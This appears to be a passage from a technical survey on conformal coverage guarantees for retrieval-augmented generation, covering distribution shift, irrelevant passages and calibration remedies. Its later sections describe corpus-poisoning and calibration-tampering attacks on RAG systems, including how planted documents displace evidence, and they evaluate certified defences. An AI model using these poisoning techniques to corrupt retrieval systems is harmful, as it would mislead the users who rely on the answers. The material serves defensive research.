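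Under the default setting, the theorem guarantees that a set contains the supporting document with probability at least 80%, provided the new query is exchangeable with the calibration queries. Exchangeability is doubtful for a live agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced many of the 239 calibration queries by splitting multi-hop questions, with the correct answers in its prompt, whereas the agent writes queries based on what it has read, and training keeps changing how it writes them. Even if the guarantee held for every search, when a question needs two documents from two searches, the probability of getting both would only be guaranteed to be at least 60%.

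Zhu and colleagues also limit each set to five documents, which can override the calibrated threshold. They report accuracy and document counts, but not how often the sets contained the evidence. The results for Qwen2.5-3B show why a higher coverage target isn't always better:

| Coverage target | Documents per search | Single-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2.4 | 47.6% | 29.4% |
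| 80% | 3.4 | 49.8% | 32.8% |
| 95% | 4.8 | 50.4% | 23.4% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the 9.4-point drop on multi-hop questions to noise from the extra documents. The 95% target may not have been met, because the threshold may have required more documents than the maximum of five. The sets averaged 4.8 documents, so at least 80% of them contained five.

### Conformal signals in training

CAS trains the agent with reinforcement learning, comparing five attempts at each question and reinforcing the better ones. If the average negative log-probability of an attempt's answer tokens is above a threshold, indicating low confidence, CAS halves the attempt's influence on training. Lucky guesses therefore get less reinforcement and confident wrong answers get the full penalty, but unsure wrong answers get only half the penalty, which seems less desirable.

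Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold during training so that about 25% of attempts count as low-confidence. This method changes the permitted error rate after each observation and doesn't require exchangeability. With these settings, the theorem for the basic version of the method bounds the gap between the actual and target rates after T steps by 0.755/(0.005T). After about 350 steps, roughly the length of training, the bound is 43 percentage points, which is nearly useless, but the actual rate stayed close to its target.

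The theorem concerns the share of attempts labelled low-confidence, not the share that are wrong. The score is computed from the answer the model wrote, so a confident wrong answer falls inside the conformal set, and the trained agent has no guaranteed error rate.

The evidence for CAS is its accuracy. Averaged over seven datasets, Qwen3-8B reached 46.4% with CAS, compared with 40.0% for Search-R1, the agent CAS builds on, and 44.6% for the later Search-R2. With Qwen2.5-3B, CAS reached 40.1%, compared with 33.6% for Search-R1. Removing the confidence weighting lowered CAS's accuracy to 38.4%, and using a fixed three documents per search lowered it to 38.9%, so either component alone provided most of the gain.

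Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, build reliability into the training goal more directly. They train an agent to minimise cost subject to a conformal constraint on reliability, adjusting the policy and the threshold together. CAS has no such constraint. To get a coverage guarantee for CAS's answers, a team would have to freeze the trained agent and calibrate its final answers on new questions.

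## Irrelevant passages, missing evidence and changed data

A conformal guarantee can hold even when retrieval is bad, as long as it is equally bad for the calibration questions and the new ones. If irrelevant passages appear at a constant rate, the answer sets get larger but coverage is maintained. Missing gold passages violate a condition that many of these guarantees rely on. If irrelevant passages become more common after calibration, the new questions are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and coverage can fall without warning.

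### A small example of each problem

Suppose a system chooses among four answers to the Judy Garland question, and a team calibrates it on 99 questions with a 90% target. The system keeps every answer whose probability reaches a cut-off. The invented numbers below compare a system with clean prompts and one where half of the passages are irrelevant, in calibration as well as in use:

| | Clean prompts | Half the passages irrelevant |
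|---|---|---|
| James Mason | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Gary Busey | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Kris Kristofferson | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Bradley Cooper | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Calibrated cut-off | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Answer set | Mason | Mason, Busey, Kristofferson |

The irrelevant passages lower the model's confidence in correct answers, so calibration lowers the cut-off and two wrong names enter the set. Coverage is still at least 90%, because the calibration prompts contained the same kind of irrelevant passages as the new prompts.

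Suppose the team calibrated only on questions whose gold passage was in the candidate pool, and 150 of 1,000 new questions lack theirs. The guarantee covers only the other 850, so it ensures an average of 765 correct answers. If the generator also answers 40 of the 150 correctly, the total is 805, which is short of 900 because of the candidate-pool ceiling. Including such questions in calibration with a score of infinity, as Yu and colleagues do, would usually make the threshold infinite here, because the evidence is missing for 15% of questions and the permitted error is only 10%.

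To illustrate the problem of changed data, suppose the threshold excludes the correct answer for 5% of questions with clean prompts and 30% of questions with mostly irrelevant prompts. If 20% of the calibration prompts are mostly irrelevant, the failure rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, which meets a 10% target. The team then adds a large batch of documents to the collection, and the share of mostly irrelevant prompts rises to 60%. With the same threshold, the failure rate is now 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%, and nothing in the output shows that coverage has dropped to 80%.

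Users' questions can cause a similar change even when the collection stays the same. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" The retriever looks for similar text, so it tends to find pages that share the false premise. A system calibrated on neutral questions would retrieve more misleading passages than its threshold allows for. An attacker can deliberately cause the same kind of change by planting passages in the collection.

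### How irrelevant documents affect set sizes

*URAG* measured the effect of irrelevant documents on eight RAG methods, using multiple-choice questions and a 90% coverage target. In one experiment, each search returned ten random documents in addition to the usual ten. The table shows the results for plain RAG with Llama 3.1 8B on tasks about code changes (LCA), fact-checking in conversations (DialFact) and simple programming (ODEX):

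| Dataset | Accuracy: no retrieval | Accuracy: ten documents | Accuracy: ten random ones added | Set size: no retrieval | Set size: ten documents | Set size: ten random ones added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | 21% | 76% | 22% | 4.64 | 2.46 | 4.47 |
| DialFact | 47% | 72% | 47% | 2.55 | 2.05 | 2.36 |
| ODEX | 88% | 86% | 85% | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.64 |

On LCA and DialFact, the random documents removed almost all of the accuracy gain from retrieval, even though the original ten documents were still there. Coverage stayed between 90% and 93% in every case in the table, presumably because the calibration searches returned random documents too. On ODEX, the model could answer most questions without retrieval, so neither kind of document made much difference.

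The lowest coverage of any method was 84%, for HyDE on LCA. HyDE searches with a hypothetical document that the model writes first. LCA has only 81 calibration questions and 82 test questions, so chance could explain the shortfall.

A harsher test replaced DialFact's whole collection with healthcare documents, so no search could find the evidence. With Llama 3.2 3B, plain RAG answered 24% of the questions correctly, worse than guessing among the three options. The guarantee held, with 92% coverage, but the sets contained an average of 2.6 of the three options and so gave the user almost no information.

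### Separate sets for supporting and refuting passages

Retrieved passages can also contradict each other. Conformal Evidence Sets (Jenkins and Cardei, November 2026) returns one set of passages that support a claim and another set that refute it. A language model trained to classify entailment estimates how likely each passage is to support the claim and how likely it is to contradict it. Each set has its own threshold, calibrated on claims that have gold evidence of that type. The goal is for each set to include at least one gold passage.

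The main test used VitaminC, a dataset that pairs each claim with different revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph. One claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One revision gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627, so the first belongs in the support set and the second in the refutation set. A method that returns only supporting evidence would hide this disagreement.

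By the union bound, both sets succeed together with probability at least 1 − 2α. Jenkins and Cardei checked this on 1,196 test claims with gold evidence on both sides:

| α for each side | Support coverage | Refutation coverage | Passages in support set | Both sides covered | Guaranteed for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96.6% | 96.0% | 4.9 | 92.1% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 92.1% | 92.9% | 3.3 | 84.3% | 80% |
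| 0.20 | 83.0% | 85.4% | 2.0 | 69.4% | 60% |

Each joint rate is within half a point of the product of the two separate rates on the same claims, which suggests that failures on the two sides are nearly independent. At α = 0.05, joint calibration could therefore recover only about two points.

The system also labels each claim as supported or refuted, or abstains, by comparing the strongest passages on the two sides. This verdict has no guarantee. With a weaker entailment model and a 90% target, support coverage was 87.7%, but the support sets doubled to 6.7 passages and verdict accuracy fell from 90% to 52%. Even 90% is below the 99.9% that a system would score by always answering "supported", because 803 of the 804 VitaminC claims with a single correct verdict are supported. On FEVER, where the labels are balanced, the verdicts were 80.2% accurate, compared with 80.5% when using only the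 single strongest passage. Calibration therefore did not improve the verdicts, although it did improve the evidence sets.

### Stable under distractors, short on FEVER

Adding six distractors to each claim's passages left support coverage at 92.1%, whether they were random or chosen by keyword search to resemble the claim. The harder distractors only increased the average support set from 3.3 to 3.6 passages. This stability follows from the method's design and would hold for any data. The entailment model scores each passage separately, so a distractor can't change a gold passage's score or remove it from the set. A generator that reads all the passages in one prompt has no such protection, as the LCA results show. (Jenkins and Cardei report 90.2% coverage without distractors, which should have been identical. A different sample of claims would explain the gap.)

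Coverage on FEVER fell well below target, even though the thresholds were set using 1,500 other claims from the same dataset. With a 90% target, coverage was 83.3% for support and 81.5% for refutation. The largest shortfall was 12.7 points, for refutation with an 80% target. Jenkins and Cardei had drawn the claims in the dataset's original order and attribute the shortfall to differences between Wikipedia pages. Shuffling the claims raised average coverage to 88.6% for support and 83.6% for refutation. A truly random split should average at least 90%, so some difference between the calibration and test claims must have remained.

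Thresholds also transfer badly between datasets. For a 90% target, a passage needs a support probability of about 0.08 under the VitaminC threshold and 0.60 under the FEVER one. The FEVER threshold covered only 77.9% of VitaminC claims, while the VitaminC threshold covered 93.5% of FEVER claims, but only because it happened to be lower than FEVER required.

A small live pilot combined changed data with missing evidence. Jenkins and Cardei turned 60 VitaminC claims into questions, retrieved eight passages for each from a collection of 15,000, and had Qwen2.5-7B answer them. The answers yielded 194 claims, of which 170 were remarks about missing context. Retrieval found no supporting passage for 176 of the claims. The support set included a supporting passage for 17 of the other 18, so coverage was 94% among claims with retrieved support but only 9% among all claims.

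The system also failed to detect missing evidence. It labelled 54.5% of the claims that had no supporting passage as supported, and it never abstained on the 142 claims with no evidence either way. On FEVER, it abstained on 73% of the claims that lacked enough evidence. The loose VitaminC threshold probably explains much of the difference, since a passage with a support probability of only 0.08 prevents an empty set.

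### False claims in the answer

Chen and colleagues (March 2026) studied the filter that deletes unsupported claims later in the pipeline. They assumed a perfect retriever and gave the generator a reference text sufficient to answer each question: a Wikipedia page for biographies, an annotated passage for Natural Questions, and background knowledge written by GPT-5 nano for mathematics problems. The experiments therefore test only the generator and the filter, and don't cover cases where evidence is missing.

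Supplying the reference text made answers more likely to contain enough correct information for every model size and dataset. The effect was large for biographies and Natural Questions. In mathematics, it shrank as models grew, since larger models could do more of the reasoning without the text. On biographies of little-known people, Qwen3-4B with references performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 with the same references.

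Chen and colleagues tested small entailment models and several ways of having a language model rate claims. Numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no ones, and averaging five ratings helped, but step-by-step reasoning and highlighted evidence gave no reliable gain. Giving the rating model the reference text helped the filter keep more true claims.

To separate the filter's effect from the generator's, they also measure how often sufficient answers remain sufficient after filtering. If 80 of 100 answers contain enough information before filtering and 60 of those still do afterwards, 60% of answers are sufficient overall, but the filter preserved 75% of the initially sufficient ones.

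The guarantee broke when Chen and colleagues set the threshold with 50 annotated examples from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of answers with no false claims could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Filtering with some entailment scores kept the share on target but deleted many more true claims, and it no longer kept the share on target with other generators.

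In the second, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote the false claims, and the researchers kept only those that the model judged it could have produced itself. The share of answers with no false claims fell sharply as more false claims were added. A steep fall is expected because one surviving false claim makes the whole answer a failure. If each false claim has an independent 10% chance of passing the filter, an answer with one fails 10% of the time, and an answer with five fails 41%.

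The experiment added these distractors to the finished answers, not to the retrieved context. It shows how the filter handles plausible false claims, but not how often an irrelevant passage causes a generator to write one. A distractor in the retrieved context might have no effect on the answer, or it might cause several related errors.

### A certified risk for a RAG configuration

A team can also hold the whole system fixed and calculate an upper bound on its expected loss. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) does this for a configuration that specifies the number of retrieved examples, the number of generated answers and how different those answers must be. The loss is 1 minus the word overlap between the best answer and the reference. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the expected loss is below this bound. With δ = 0.10 and an average loss of 0.30 on 1,000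 calibration questions, the bound is about 0.33.

Kang and colleagues also prove that retrieval lowers this bound with a certain probability, under four main conditions:

- The retriever scores relevant examples above irrelevant ones on average, and the gap between them doesn't vary too much.
- The knowledge base is large and contains enough examples of every possible output.
- The model does better than chance without retrieval, and it gives each relevant example at least a share d⁺ of its attention.
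- The number of retrieved examples is greater than 2/d⁺.

Most retrievers would probably meet the first condition on familiar topics. The second is hard to meet for rare facts, which are often the reason for using retrieval. The proof also treats the language model as a single attention layer and each retrieved example as a single token. It defines "relevant" as having the same meaning as the query, so the theorem describes solved examples for the model to imitate. It doesn't cover a passage that contains the evidence for an answer, such as a biography of James Mason.

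The conditions also seem to conflict. With 30 retrieved examples, d⁺ must be above 2/30, or 6.7%. Attention shares add to 100%, so fewer than 15 examples can each have a share that large. But for a large knowledge base, the paper's own result on retrieval quality implies an average of about 27 or more relevant examples.

Even if the theorem holds as stated, its guarantee is weak for prompts with few retrieved examples. With a very large knowledge base, the guaranteed probability that retrieval lowers the bound is at most 1 − 25/(16N) for N retrieved examples, which is 90% for 15 examples and 69% for five. For a single example the formula is negative, so there is no guarantee.

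In the experiments, the bound fell as Llama 2 7B received more examples, for all four retrievers tested. The tasks included writing email subject lines and turning structured data into text, so the results don't show what happens when a gold passage is missing. A team can compute the bound with and without retrieval on its own calibration questions, which requires none of the four conditions. This comparison is worth making because retrieval can make answers worse. On *URAG*'s health questions, plain RAG gave wrong answers to 12% of the questions that the model had answered correctly without retrieval.

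C-RAG also gives an error bound that allows for changed data. It requires a limit ρ on the Hellinger distance between the old and new distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For a system with a 10% error rate, the bound is 20% at a distance of 0.1 and 33% at 0.2, before any increase to allow for a limited calibration sample.

In the earlier example, the share of mostly irrelevant prompts rose from 20% to 60%, which is a distance of 0.30 if nothing else changes. The true error rate is 20%, but the bound would be 48% because it has to cover the worst possible change of that size. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the bound remained informative up to a distance of 0.2. They created the changed test sets by reweighting examples, so they knew the exact distance. A team with a live system wouldn't know it, and would need labelled new questions to estimate it reliably.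 The team could use those questions to recalibrate instead.

### Changing the model's settings

Exchangeability can fail even if the questions and passages stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models under 12 combinations of settings, changing only numerical precision and temperature, which controls how concentrated a model's probabilities are. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, they deployed the models with 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same settings, but averaged 63.9% when it used others. The worst calibration setting gave 50.8%.

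For example, suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, and the calibrated cut-off is 0.25, so the set contains the first two. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which drops the second answer from the set. If that answer was correct, the set no longer contains the correct answer. Other mismatches in the study caused little harm or raised coverage, so a team can't apply a standard correction.

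RAG systems have more settings that can change in this way, including the retriever, the number of passages and the prompt.

### Recalibration, groups and weights

The remedies for changed data differ mainly in what the team has to know:

| Remedy | What the team needs | When coverage is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Labelled questions from the new conditions | Future questions resemble the new sample |
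| Group-wise calibration | Labelled questions for each group, and the group of every new question | Only the mix of groups has changed |
| Reweighting | Unlabelled new questions, or the new mix of cases | Similar inputs still produce similar scores |
| Largest threshold | Labelled questions for every possible condition | The new condition is on the list |

Recalibration is the most reliable option because the team doesn't need to know what changed. If the rate of irrelevant passages has risen, recalibrating on data with the new rate restores coverage but makes the sets larger. Chen and colleagues tried the equivalent for claim filters by putting false claims into both the calibration and test answers. When false claims replaced 25% of the true ones in the test answers, calibrating at the same rate brought the filter back to its target but left many more answers empty. Calibrating at 10% left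 the filter well short of the target. Recalibration can't make up for missing gold passages.

Group-wise calibration is useful when the mix of questions changes. In the running example, separate thresholds for clean prompts and prompts with mostly irrelevant passages would keep coverage at 90% whatever the mix. But a live system can't directly identify which prompts have mostly irrelevant passages, so it would have to group prompts by something it can measure, such as the relevance rating of the best passage.

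Jenkins and Cardei grouped FEVER claims by the first letter of the Wikipedia page's name and set a separate threshold for each group with at least 30 calibration examples. Support coverage rose from 83.3% to 86.9% for a 90% target and from 91.4% to 94.6% for a 95% target. They chose this method after seeing coverage fall short of the targets, so the gains are only suggestive.

Reweighting keeps the old labels but gives more influence to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* introduced the standard version. Each question's weight is how common its type is in the new data, divided by how common it was in the old data. The threshold is the smallest score t for which

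(total weight of calibration scores at or below t) / (total calibration weight + weight of the new question) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration prompts are clean and 20 are mostly irrelevant, while 40% of new prompts are clean and 60% are mostly irrelevant. Each clean calibration prompt gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each mostly irrelevant one gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The 100 weighted prompts then provide roughly as much information as 50 equally weighted ones. If only 2 of the 100 calibration prompts had been mostly irrelevant, each would have a weight of 30. A new prompt of that type would account for 30/130, or 23%, of the total weight, which exceeds the permitted 10%, so the threshold would be infinite.

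Nobody knows these weights for ordinary text. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, estimate them by training a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. They also replace the new question's weight with the largest calibration weight, which gives one threshold for the whole batch and avoids some infinite thresholds. But the guarantee then allows coverage to fall below 1 − α by an amount that depends on how much the scores have changed, which a team can't measure without labels.

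They tested the method on 16 models by calibrating on one subject of the MMLU benchmark and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With standard calibration, every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half. Reweighting raised the median coverage for every model and made the prediction sets modestly larger. Coverage rose most where it had been lowest, which suggests that the method did more than enlarge every set equally.

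Lin and colleagues' classifier takes only the questions as input, which is a serious limitation for RAG. If the document collection gets worse while users keep asking the same things, the classifier can't distinguish new questions from old ones, so all the weights are close to 1 and the threshold barely changes. To detect the change, a team would have to include the retrieved passages in the classifier's input.

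Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest a more cautious approach for settings that may change without notice. They calibrate a threshold for each combination of settings and always use the largest. This is valid for every combination they calibrated, but the sets are usually larger than necessary. A RAG team could do the same for a few known retrievers or versions of its collection if it ran the calibration questions through each one.

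## Poisoned document collections and calibration data

An attacker can undermine a conformal RAG system in two places. Planting documents in the searchable collection, known as corpus poisoning, changes what the system retrieves. Tampering with the calibration set, for example by changing the recorded answers, shifts the threshold. Planted documents usually affect only the questions they target, but a wrong threshold affects every question.

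Planted documents that enter the collection before calibration and stay there affect calibration questions and new questions alike, so the threshold allows for them just as it allows for accidentally irrelevant documents. Dubey, Guha and Huo (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction*, prove this for a system that combines several collections, provided the attacker doesn't know the calibration questions and the planted text never changes. An attacker who knows the calibration questions can target only other questions, and the threshold may then exclude too many correct answers. Documents planted after calibration can have the same effect.

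### How much average coverage an attack can remove

Suppose a system has coverage of at least 1 − α without an attack, and an attack changes the answer sets for at most a share e of users' questions. A set can then miss the correct answer only if it would have missed it anyway or if the attack changed it. By the union bound,

P(the answer set contains a correct answer) ≥ 1 − α − e.

With α = 0.10 and e = 0.02, about 100 of 1,000 questions may fail without any attack, and the attack can add at most 20 failures. Average coverage is therefore at least 88%.

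Like C-RAG's bound for changed data, this limits only the average. The attacker chooses where the extra failures fall, so coverage on the 20 targeted questions may be zero. A team could easily overlook this, because on a test sample of 400 questions chance alone moves measured coverage by about 1.5 percentage points.

The quantity e is a share of questions, not documents. One planted document could affect a question that makes up 2% of all traffic, while a thousand other planted documents might never match anything users ask.

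### What planted passages do to each design

What happens to a targeted question depends on how the system selects passages and writes answers. The conclusions in this table are reasoning from the definitions of the designs, not experimental results:

| Design | Can planted passages remove the gold passage? | Does the correct answer stay in the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed similarity threshold over the whole collection, union of separate answer sets | No | Yes, if it was there before |
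| Top-K cut, union of separate answer sets | Yes, if enough of them rank higher | Yes, if the gold passage survives the cut |
| Scores that depend on the other passages | Yes, and one may be enough | No guarantee |
| One shared prompt | Depends on the selection rule | No guarantee, even if the gold passage survives |

With a fixed similarity threshold, adding other passages can't push the gold passage below it, because the gold passage's score depends only on that passage and the question. If the generator also reads each passage separately, as in TRAQ, the gold passage contributes the same answers to the union of answer sets.

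Planted passages do add false answers to the union. If an attacker plants three passages that name Cary Grant as Judy Garland's co-star, "Cary Grant" joins James Mason and the other names in the set. At TRAQ's settings, the system must also generate another 30 answers for each planted passage. Without a limit on the number of passages, an attacker could make the system very slow or the set too long to read.

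This protection can fail in two ways. Keyword scores such as BM25 depend on how common each word is in the collection, so planted documents can change the gold passage's score unless the team freezes those statistics. Merging similar answers can also break the protection if a planted answer replaces the correct one as its group's representative.

When m planted passages rank above a gold passage of rank r, its rank becomes r + m, so it passes a top-K cut only if r + m ≤ K. With TRAQ's limit of 20 passages, a gold passage at rank 3 stays in the top 20 after up to 17 such insertions and one at rank 18 after up to two, but 20 insertions displace any gold passage.

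Scores that depend on the other passages are more fragile. Suppose a system divides each similarity by the highest one for that question and keeps passages that score at least 0.95. A gold passage with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.98 if the highest similarity is 0.82. One planted passage with a similarity of 0.90 lowers that score to 0.89, so the system drops the gold passage.

When all the retrieved passages share one prompt, a misleading passage can cancel the effect of the gold passage even if the gold passage is still there. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) made one of the ten passages in an ordinary RAG prompt misleading. Mistral 7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, fell from 69% to 16%.

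### How often planted documents reach the prompt

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured displacement directly in November 2026. They used 623 questions on two scientific collections and planted five documents for each question, one question at a time. Those five documents made up only 0.10% to 0.14% of the collection. The hybrid retriever in the table combines BM25's ranking with one based on meaning:

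| Collection and retriever | Relevant document in top ten, before | Relevant document in top ten, after | Planted document in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, BM25 | 80.0% | 74.0% | 100% |
| SciFact, hybrid | 66.3% | 54.7% | 100% |
| NFCorpus, BM25 | 67.8% | 61.9% | 87.6% |
| NFCorpus, hybrid | 62.2% | 55.1% | 91.0% |

The BM25 result on SciFact fits the condition r + m ≤ K. All five planted documents reached the top ten for nearly every question, leaving room for only the five best original documents. The 6% of questions that lost their evidence must therefore be those whose first relevant document had ranked between sixth and tenth.

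Most questions that had evidence before the attack kept it, so displacement is the smaller problem here. Nearly every prompt would contain planted text, which is a serious weakness for a system with one shared prompt but a much smaller one for a union. Displacement gets worse when an attacker targets many questions at once. When Sung and colleagues planted documents for all the SciFact questions together, the planted documents made up 22% of the collection, and BM25 found a relevant document for only 55% of the questions.

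The attacker also doesn't need to know a question's exact wording. On long SciFact questions, the attacker's documents still reached the hybrid retriever's top ten 39.5% of the time when they were based on about a fifth of each question's important words.

Sung and colleagues also tried rejecting documents that repeat too much of the question. One setting blocked every planted document that contained the full question. On clean data, this setting lowered nDCG, a ranking-quality score from 0 to 1, only from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact, but from 0.267 to 0.134 on NFCorpus. A filter like this can lower the candidate-pool ceiling even without an attack. The experiment ended at retrieval, so it did not measure wrong answers.

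### Voting instead of a union

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, was the first defence to certify generated text against planted passages. It divides the retrieved passages into small groups, by default one passage each, and has the model answer from each group separately. It then combines the answers in a way that limits each one's influence.

For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. If one planted passage enters the top ten, it displaces only the lowest-ranked passage, so the other nine votes don't change. Suppose six of those votes are for James Mason and three for Kris Kristofferson. The planted passage can raise Kristofferson's total to at most four, so Mason wins regardless of what the passage contains. With a 5–4 split, the planted vote could produce a tie, so the answer can't be certified.

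For short free-text answers, RobustRAG counts keywords. If all ten passages yield an answer, by default it keeps the keywords that appear in at least two of those answers, and the model writes a final answer from those keywords alone. The certification procedure lists every keyword set the attacker could produce and checks that each leads to a correct answer. A separate version for longer text adds up the model's next-word probabilities across passages.

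With one planted passage in ten, the certified accuracy of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on short-answer questions. It fell to zero when five in ten were planted. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

A team can compute certificates for test questions but not for live ones, because the computation requires the clean passages and the reference answer. The test results still support a statistical guarantee. If 38 of 100 randomly chosen questions have a certificate, then with 95% confidence, at least about 30% of similar questions have one.

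Unions and votes both keep an answer if at least t passages support it, with t = 1 for a union. Suppose g clean passages supporting the correct answer remain after any displacement by planted passages, and m planted passages all support one false answer that no clean passage supports. The rule keeps the correct answer and excludes the false one only if m < t ≤ g, which requires g to be larger than m.

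If four clean passages name James Mason and one planted passage names Cary Grant, a threshold of two votes keeps Mason and excludes Grant. For an obscure fact that appears in only one passage, the same threshold would also exclude the correct answer, while a union of the answers from all passages would keep both the correct answer and the planted one. Voting therefore suits facts that many documents repeat, but a union is better for rare facts if the user can tolerate false alternatives.

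Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, make the related criticism that RobustRAG needs several passages that each answer the question alone, but retrievers often don't find that many. Multi-hop questions are harder still, and Xiang and colleagues tested only single-hop ones.

### PRA-RAG and RAGPart

Two newer defences act before the model writes an answer. Their certificates concern the retrieved material and don't ensure a correct answer:

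| Method | What it certifies | Number of planted passages | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA-RAG (July 2026) | A limit on how far the selected passages' combined embedding can move | One in eight at the default settings | About 6 seconds per question with Mistral 7B, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG |
| RAGPart (December 2025) | Planted documents stay out of the top results, under assumptions about how they work | Up to two, with two of five fragments altered in each | Ten stored vectors per document instead of one |

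In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) form all 56 three-passage subsets of eight retrieved passages and represent each subset as a vector. They choose the subset at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of these vectors, then give the model a weighted average of that subset's embeddings.

The guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to be free of planted text. With one planted passage, 35 of the 56 subsets are clean, but with two, only 20 are, so the condition fails. Even when the condition holds, the certified limit is loose. On Natural Questions, it allowed the combined embedding to rotate by about 70 degrees with Mistral 7B and about 100 degrees with Vicuna 7B, although vectors 90 degrees apart already have no similarity. Choosing a clean subset also requires assuming that clean and poisoned subsets form separate clusters.

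PRA-RAG did much better in tests than its certificate guarantees. On Natural Questions with Mistral 7B, a standard poisoning attack succeeded 46% of the time against ordinary RAG and 1% against PRA-RAG. PRA-RAG also raised accuracy under attack from 26% to 62%. RobustRAG was more accurate, at 66%, but the attack succeeded 9% of the time. The accuracy gap was larger on the multi-hop dataset HotpotQA, where PRA-RAG reached 37% and RobustRAG 56%. A low attack success rate isn't enough for a conformal system, because the pipeline must also produce the correct answer under attack.

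Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *RAGSentinel* that their filter removes all planted passages if these make up less than half of the retrieved passages and affect an encoder's internal state differently from clean ones. The filter keeps at most half of the retrieved passages (rounded up), and the theorem doesn't ensure that the gold passage is among those kept.

RAGPart works on the search index. It splits each document into fragments, embeds each fragment, and averages the embeddings in different combinations. Each combination produces its own ranked list, and the system keeps the documents that appear in the most lists.

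Five fragments can form ten combinations of three. If an attacker has altered two fragments, nine combinations contain at least one of them, but only three contain both. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging makes a single altered fragment in a combination harmless, which leaves three harmful combinations. Without that assumption, the condition that fewer than half of the combinations are harmful fails. They also point out that the usual majority guarantee doesn't apply when the system returns several documents. Returning only one restores the guarantee but makes retrieval much less useful.

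A fluent, relevant but false document, such as a plausible passage about Cary Grant in *A Star Is Born*, gets past RAGPart because it needs no unusual fragment to rank highly. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can stop such documents.

### Tampered calibration examples

Tampering with a few calibration examples lowers coverage by a predictable amount. If an attacker replaces five of the highest of 99 calibration scores with very low ones, the new 90th smallest score is the old 85th, so average coverage falls from 90% to 85%.

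To restore the guarantee, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, compute the most cautious threshold that the original data could have produced if at most k examples were altered. If altered scores can take any value, this means moving up k ranks. With k = 5, the team uses the 95th smallest score. At least 90 of the 95 smallest scores are genuine, so the threshold is at least as high as the original 90th smallest. Coverage is again at least 90%, but the sets are larger. With 99 questions, this works for up to nine altered examples, and with ten the threshold is infinite.

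If the attacker can only make small changes to the inputs or switch labels, a more detailed calculation can give smaller sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues also protect against altered test inputs by giving each candidate the best score it could have had before the alteration. They developed both methods for data such as images and graphs.

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, use voting instead, and also cover attackers who add or delete examples. They split the calibration data into several parts, assigning each example by a fixed function of its content. Each part produces its own threshold and prediction set, and the final set keeps the labels that appear in enough of these sets. With ten parts and a 90% target, a label must appear in at least eight sets. If it appears in all ten, an attacker who adds or deletes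 two examples can't remove it from the final set, because those changes affect at most two of the ten sets.

The required number of votes comes from a binomial distribution, which assumes that the ten sets succeed or fail independently, but they are dependent because they all concern the same new question. With 99 examples in each part and no ties, average coverage under this rule is about 88%. In Scholten and Günnemann's image-classification experiments, coverage on clean data stayed at its target, so the shortfall may be small in practice.

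Applying either method to RAG raises further problems. A single planted document can change 40 calibration scores if the retriever returns it for 40 calibration questions, so limiting the number of altered calibration examples is not the same as limiting the number of planted documents. Splitting the data also increases the number of labels needed. Dividing TRAQ's 300 calibration questions into ten parts leaves 30 in each, barely enough for a 0.05 share of the error budget.

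Free text makes voting harder as well. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains that certifying each word by majority vote is not enough, because the certificate for one word assumes that the earlier words stay the same, and an attacker may change those too. Voting on complete short answers avoids this problem, provided the system can reliably tell which answers mean the same thing.

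### A conformal guarantee with a corruption certificate

No published method seems to combine a conformal guarantee with a poisoning certificate for an ordinary RAG system that writes free-text answers from one document collection. The closest is a September 2026 method by Dubey and colleagues for federated RAG, where several organisations keep their own documents. Each organisation's system, called a node, scores the same fixed list of candidate answers, and a central hub combines the scores.

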